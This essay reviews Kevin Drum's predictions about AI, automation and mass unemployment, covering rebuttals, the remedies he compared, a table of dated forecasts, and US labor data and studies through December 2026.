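Drum did propose a test, which *When robots do the work* (Birch, 2013) quotes. He told readers to watch whether the five trends rebounded once the economy picked up, and said that if they kept sliding, a new era had begun. By 2017 the economy had picked up and jobs had become steadily more plentiful, as Drum agreed. His 2017 essay repeats four of the trends but leaves out job openings.

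### Two rebuttals

The Brookings op-ed *For the Last Time, Robots Do NOT Cause Unemployment* called Drum's 2013 essay a case of "technophobia". John Maynard Keynes had warned of technological unemployment in 1930, and a group of public intellectuals warned the president of a "cybernation revolution" in 1964. Between 1964 and 2007 the fastest computer became a billion times faster, yet median household income rose by about 75 percent, and unemployment was no higher than 5 percent in 2007. Drum had also written that the weavers' descendants found work no one could have imagined, and Brookings replied that we cannot imagine the work of 2040 either.

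Computing power has grown a billionfold without mass unemployment, which is a good reason to distrust any simple link between the two. Drum's Lake Michigan story was meant to answer this objection by showing that repeated doubling has almost no visible effect until the last few doublings. His argument also doesn't require him to imagine what new jobs might appear, because machines that can do any job could do those too.

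Brookings also suggested that if technology cut the demand for labor by a quarter, everyone might work a quarter less instead of a quarter of workers losing their jobs. Hourly pay would then have to rise by a third to keep incomes the same. That has happened gradually in the past, but it cannot work when the demand for labor approaches zero.

In *Chill*, an essay for Wired, the journalist James Surowiecki (2017) proposed two tests that are easier to apply: if automation were transforming the US economy, productivity would be rising sharply and jobs would be harder to find. Productivity is output per hour of work, so it should jump when machines let a firm make as much with fewer people. Neither change was happening. Workers were not changing jobs unusually often either, and wages were rising, if slowly. UnHerd (2017) presented the essay as a counterweight to scarier forecasts.

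Drum called the productivity argument one of the two "absolute worst" against his view. He agreed that productivity growth was low, but only because AI did not exist yet, so no statistic could show its effects. This is a sound defense of a forecast about the 2030s, but it does not fit well with his evidence from after 2000. He attributed those trends, including the falling labor share, to older kinds of automation, which should have raised productivity too. He could not then dismiss the productivity figures because automation had barely started. His reply will also stop working once businesses use AI widely, because Surowiecki's tests will then be fair.

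### Winners, losers and voters

Drum thought it obvious that the owners of capital would gain, because they would own the robots. Everyone else sells labor, and "no work means no money." He expected robot-made goods to become very cheap, which would lessen the harm. He also expected the rich to come around eventually, because they need customers.

Unpopular Front quotes the abstract of an economics paper that casts doubt on that last hope. Suppose a firm replaces a worker and saves $50,000 a year, and the worker then spends $50,000 less, spread evenly across a hundred firms including that one. The firm loses $500 in sales and keeps the rest of the saving. Every firm has the same incentive, so in the paper's model they automate until workers and owners are both worse off, even though they foresee this. For Drum to be right, business owners would have to press the government for a collective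 solution, since none gains by holding back alone.

In the meantime he expected a revolt. He thought working-class job losses had helped elect Donald Trump in 2016, and that mass automation would produce a backlash that would make 2016 "look like a gentle breeze" and be led by more effective demagogues. He had little faith in the government. Steven Mnuchin, then the Treasury secretary, had said the problem was 50 to 100 years away, and a 48-page White House report on AI from the Obama years had less than a page on the economy. Drum predicted that conservatives would treat each round of layoffs as a one-off event, as he thought they did with droughts and hurricanes, because they would dislike the solution, which was redistribution. He thought Democrats were too busy with current fights to take up the problem. In National Review, Andrew Stuttaford called Drum's proposals "leftish" but worth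 more than a look, and Drum replied that he would sincerely like to hear a conservative alternative.

### The remedies he compared

The 2017 essay discusses seven policies. Drum had the least respect for the first, a larger welfare state with free health care and unemployment benefits that never run out. This policy would still treat people without jobs as if they should be looking for work, and Drum called it burying our heads in the sand.

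Drum next considered universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the state to everyone, whether or not they work. He distinguished a modest version, low enough that people would still want jobs, from a generous one that would pay for a satisfying life. He thought the generous version was the most likely outcome once voters accepted that joblessness was nobody's fault. Eventually, the state might set the payment high enough to get people to quit jobs that robots could do better. The experiments he could point to were much smaller. Finland was paying some unemployed people about $700 a month, which they kept if they found work. Swiss voters had rejected a basic income in 2016.

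His other four proposals are mostly ways to raise money, so they could be combined with a basic income. Bill Gates had endorsed a tax on robots that would match the taxes on human workers. Drum objected that it would make goods more expensive and, unless every country adopted it, drive robot labor abroad. He saw some use for it in slowing automation during the transition. The demand example above gives a better reason for such a tax, because it would make each firm pay for the sales that firm costs the others.

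The most radical idea was for the government to own every intelligent robot, auction their services to private companies and divide the proceeds among the population. This would prevent a few people from owning the robots, but Drum admitted that it would take a radical change in American politics. Another idea, a flat 90 percent tax on all income, would leave the robots privately owned. A business owner who made $10 million would keep $1 million, which Drum thought was enough of an incentive to carry on.

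The last proposal was a wealth tax for a world in which robots make nearly everything cheap. Beachfront property, penthouses and original Rembrandts would still be scarce, and the rich would bid up their prices, so Drum wanted to tax such goods heavily. He wrote that the rich would get these luxuries and everyone else would get everything else.

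## How the predictions compare with events up to December 2026

The United States has not yet needed any of these remedies. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, lower than a year earlier. But Drum also predicted dates for driverless vehicles, computer hardware, AI progress and the loss of particular kinds of work, and many of those dates have passed.

In his 2017 essay for Mother Jones, Drum borrowed forecasts from the Oxford and Yale survey of machine-learning researchers, the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), the World Economic Forum, a group of AI experts writing in Scientific American, and Kai-Fu Lee, a former Google executive who invests in Chinese AI startups. Drum cited these forecasts together to alarm his readers and did not vouch for each one, so they should count for less than his own in judging him.

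| Made | Claim | Whose | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Fully autonomous cars on the market | Carmakers, quoted | 2020 | Wrong |
| 2017 | Rich countries lose 5 million jobs to robots | World Economic Forum, quoted | 2020 | Apparently wrong |
| Dec. 2016 | Fully autonomous cars | Drum | About 2021 | Wrong |
| 2017 | Driverless trucks in full production, millions of drivers out of work | Drum | "Within a few years" | Wrong |
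| Nov. 2018 | Driverless cars that ordinary customers can buy or lease | Drum | 2022 | Wrong |
| May 2013 | The average computer matches a brain | Drum | 2025 | Wrong |
| Aug. 2023 | Driverless cars that can go anywhere | Drum | 2025 | Wrong |
| 2017 | Visible progress toward AI | Drum | About 2025 | Right |
| July 2017 | Mass unemployment begins | Drum | 2025 (headline), about 2027 (text) | Headline wrong, text not yet due |
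| 2017 | AI replaces half of all jobs | Lee, quoted | 2027 | Not yet due, very unlikely |
| 2017 | 40 percent of the 500 biggest companies vanish | AI experts, quoted | 2027 | Not yet due |
| 2017 | AI can fully automate translators, transcribers, drivers and shop staff | Survey, quoted | 2020s | Not yet due |
| Spring 2024 | AI replaces cashiers, truck drivers and groundskeepers in large numbers | Drum | "A few years" | Not yet due, no sign of it |
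| 2017 | 38 percent of US jobs at high risk of automation | PwC, quoted | Early 2030s | Not yet due |
| Jan. 2025 | Superintelligence | Drum | 2033 | Not yet due |
| 2017 | All routine jobs gone | Drum, from the survey | Mid-2030s | Not yet due |
| 2017 | Perhaps half of workers out of a job | Drum | About 2037 | Not yet due |
| 2013, 2017 | Human-level AI | Drum | 2040, then about 2045 | Not yet due |
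| 2017 | AI can do any human task | Survey, quoted | 2060 | Not yet due |

The World Economic Forum's figure of 5 million jobs lost to robots is hard to check because nobody counts such losses. But US unemployment was about 3.5 percent at the end of 2019, and the pandemic caused the huge job losses of 2020.

Drum also rounded some of the survey's dates down, putting retail work in the 2020s and surgery in the 2040s. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace and colleagues reported the years by which the surveyed researchers gave AI an even chance at each task: 2024 for translation, 2026 for a high-school essay, 2027 for driving a truck, 2031 for retail work, 2049 for a bestselling book and 2053 for surgery. The researchers did well on the early milestones. Asterisk checked a group of these milestones around 2023 and found only one error: the researchers had been 90 percent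 sure that AI would have won at the video game Angry Birds by then.

### Cars and trucks

Drum's record is worst on driverless cars. In January 2016, he guessed that cars you could tell where to go and then ignore were seven or eight years away (Drum, 2016). He expected most states to outlaw ordinary human driving about ten years after that. By May, in Mother Jones (2016), his date was 2025, and he wondered whether he would have to bring forward his date for human-level AI too. In December, in the headline of Mother Jones' *The Road From 98% Autonomous Cars to 100% Autonomous Cars* (2016), he promised full autonomy in about five years. Two years later he changed his date to 2022, and in 2023 he changed it back to 2025.

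None of these dates proved correct. At the end of 2025 nobody could buy a car that would drive itself anywhere without supervision. In 2023 one of Drum's readers, who lived in San Francisco, was impressed by the driverless taxis there. But he thought that going from those taxis to a car that could take him to New York in December while he slept would be harder than developing the taxis in the first place.

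Drum was right about which self-driving car company to watch. In Mother Jones (2018), he told readers to forget Tesla, Uber, Ford, GM and Toyota and to watch Waymo, which he said did not make promises it couldn't keep. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022, and GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. By 2025, Waymo was selling driverless rides in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and several other cities.

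Drum's prediction that millions of truck drivers would lose their jobs started from a single delivery in October 2016, when a truck from Otto, an Uber subsidiary, carried 2,000 cases of Budweiser 120 miles across Colorado with nobody at the wheel. Uber gave up on self-driving trucks in 2018. Aurora began driverless commercial runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, with very few vehicles. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), employment in transportation and warehousing rose in October 2026 and then fell by 13,000 in November.

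### Computers and brains

Kotak, a LessWrong user, looked back at the Lake Michigan animation from Drum's 2013 essay and wrote that 2025 had passed and the lake had filled up. The lake in the animation fills on time because Drum assumed that the water would double every 18 months, but real computers fell behind. Drum had expected the average computer to reach 10 petaflops in 2025. The fastest graphics card that Nvidia sold for home computers that year does about 0.1 petaflop in standard arithmetic, a hundredth as much, which puts it ten years behind at his rate of doubling. Nvidia rates the same card at more than 3 petaflops in the much coarser arithmetic that AI models can use. That closes most of the gap, but the average computer doesn't contain such a card.

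AI advanced faster than Drum's hardware schedule implied. In 2017 he expected visible progress around 2025, but ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Many of his readers made less accurate predictions. In the comments on his 2024 post about low-wage workers, one reader expected a "hard stop" in what AI could do, and another, who thought the companies had run out of data, welcomed the "AI autumn". A third, who worked at a large AI company, said they had seen no evidence that language models contributed anything to software development.

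Later evidence counts against the readers' doubts. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

Progress in mathematics was even more striking. Mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November 2026. In December Anthropic posted a five-page paper in which its model Claude constructed a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces (reported by the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras that month). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six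 months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

Drum's standard on Jabberwocking, however, was "anything a human brain can do", which includes dull tasks as well as brilliant ones. AI still cannot do several of the dull ones.

The best AI models do not yet get easy things right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of them correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer a question and close variants of it correctly, repeatedly, the average fell to 86 percent. A cashier who got 97 percent of transactions right would make 12 mistakes in 400. Models would probably make fewer errors in ordinary work, because the exam's questions grew out of ones that some model had already failed.

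AI also struggles with visual perception, which accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. That matters a great deal for the workers Drum expected AI to replace first, because truck drivers and gardeners rely on sight throughout the day. Gardening also requires manual work, and in 2024 a reader who would gladly have hired a robot gardener found that robotic tree pruners were "just barely an idea".

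The last is doing a whole job without supervision. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models. An employer would not keep a researcher who failed at half of afternoon-length assignments. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) similarly said in January that a fully reliable remote worker that a company could plug in was "still some ways away", though some of FAI's scholars thought human-level AI already existed under a loose definition. At the time, forecasters on Metaculus expected strong AI in 2033, the year Drum gave for superintelligence.

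### Unemployment, productivity and pay

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 86,000, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell, which was possible because the labor force, meaning people who have a job or are looking for one, shrank by 178,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, says unemployment fell for the wrong reason, but also quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who found the report "awesomely strong" because most people who want work already have it.

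The unemployment rate would understate the job losses Drum predicted if AI pushed people out of the labor force altogether. The share of all adults with a job was 59.3 percent in November 2026, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). It was 59.6 percent a year earlier, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics put unemployment at 4.6 percent, and 61.1 percent shortly before the pandemic, as Haver Analytics notes.

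That is a real decline, but an aging population explains much of it. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, gives the share for people aged 25 to 54, which leaves out most students and retirees, as 80.7 percent. This is only about a point below the record, set in 2000, so a large hidden group of displaced workers is unlikely.

Hiring has still been slow, averaging 71,000 jobs a month in 2026. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that with almost no net immigration, even the past three months' average of 47,000 is enough to keep unemployment from rising. By his account, hiring is slow because the workforce is growing slowly.

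Surowiecki's two tests, sharply rising productivity and scarcer jobs, show no sign of a transformation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. That is close to the average since the 1940s and at the low end of the range for the past two years. Unemployment had fallen by more than half a percentage point in a year.

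The productivity test could miss automation that puts many people out of work but barely raises productivity. Tabarrok described a possible case in Marginal Revolution's *False Necessity is the Mother of Dumb Invention* (2024), the April post that Drum was answering that spring. American shops had begun using AI cashiers, and also human cashiers who worked remotely from countries such as the Philippines for about $3 an hour. Tabarrok feared that AI would replace the remote cashiers, with only a tiny gain because their labor was so cheap. He cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's term for this, "so-so automation". Enough of it would still cause a shortage of jobs, which is Surowiecki's other test, and no such shortage has appeared.

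Labor's share of income is the figure that best fits Drum's predictions. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and the International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

The 20-point gap between this figure and the 70 percent in Drum's 2013 essay does not mean that labor lost that much, because the two figures use different measures. In a country with a gross income of $100, for example, employees might get $50, the self-employed might earn $8 by their own labor, and $17 might go to replacing worn-out buildings and machines. Employee pay would be 50 percent of gross income. With the self-employed included and the $17 left out, labor's share in the same country would be $58 out of $83, or about 70 percent.

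The evidence on the five trends that Drum told readers to watch in 2013 is mixed. Labor's share has kept falling. Pay has also been weak, with hourly wages rising 3 percent over the year to November while prices rose 3.7 percent. But contrary to what he described, companies are now investing enormous sums in AI, and Rainey credits that spending with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November. I would not take labor's falling share as evidence that automation is displacing workers while so many people aged 25 to 54 have jobs. It fits better with higher profits, which is how Barkai explained the earlier decline.

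### Three studies of AI and employment

National totals can hide losses in small groups. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for such losses in monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and tracked employment by age from late 2022 to July 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, fell 13 percent relative to employment in less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, and were absent where they mainly used it for assistance.

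The comparison adjusts for anything that affected a whole firm at once, such as a bad year for sales. It cannot fully rule out causes that specifically affected young programmers, such as the end of the 2021 hiring boom. Still, the pattern across ages and types of use is what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners. If these young workers were 2 percent of the workforce, a 13 percent fall in their employment would so far have lowered total employment by only about a quarter of one percent.

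Humlum and Vestergaard found that using chatbots had no measurable effect on workers' earnings or hours in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time on average.

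In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than during the early years of the internet. They also found that the change had begun before ChatGPT's release.

The American payroll study seems to me the best guide to what may come, because employers can stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss anyone. But all three studies use data from 2025 or earlier, when AI agents were far weaker than they are now, so none can settle how the agents of 2026 are affecting jobs.

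The payroll study also suggests that Drum was wrong about which jobs AI would take first. He had named cashiers, truck drivers and groundskeepers. A reader replied that groundskeepers were much safer than junior lawyers and coders, which looks right so far.

### Failed forecasts and unmet conditions

Drum gave dates for his forecasts about cars and trucks, and those dates passed without the forecasts coming true. His central claim about work depends on human-level AI, which has not been reached, so 4.0 percent unemployment does not refute it. The proofs of 2026 make human-level AI more likely to arrive, but they do not support his claim because they are not evidence of whether people will still have jobs when it does.

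Drum's old reply to the statistics, that AI did not exist yet, is much weaker now that businesses use it widely. It can still defend his prediction that human-level AI will cause mass unemployment, but only if there is some way to tell when AI has reached that level. If people called AI human-level only after it had put everyone out of work, Drum would be right by definition and his prediction would be worthless as a forecast. Measures that don't depend on employment, like the exam by Kelly and colleagues or OpenAI's record of finished tasks, avoid this problem. Drum would be wrong if AI matched people on all such measures and cost less than they did, but most adults were still in paid work ten years later.

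Two of his forecasts do not depend on that condition. One is that all routine jobs will be gone by the mid-2030s. The US has about 80 million such jobs, nearly half its labor force. To lose them all by the end of 2035, the country would have to lose nearly 9 million a year, starting now, and it is currently adding fewer than a million a year. Drum would answer that the losses will come quickly at the end, but each year without large losses increases the number of jobs that would have to disappear in each remaining year.

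The other is the 2024 forecast about cashiers, truck drivers and groundskeepers. "A few years" is vague, but it can hardly mean later than 2029. He counts 6 million of these workers. If AI replaced all of them and they kept looking for work, unemployment would rise unmistakably, from 4.0 to about 7.5 percent.
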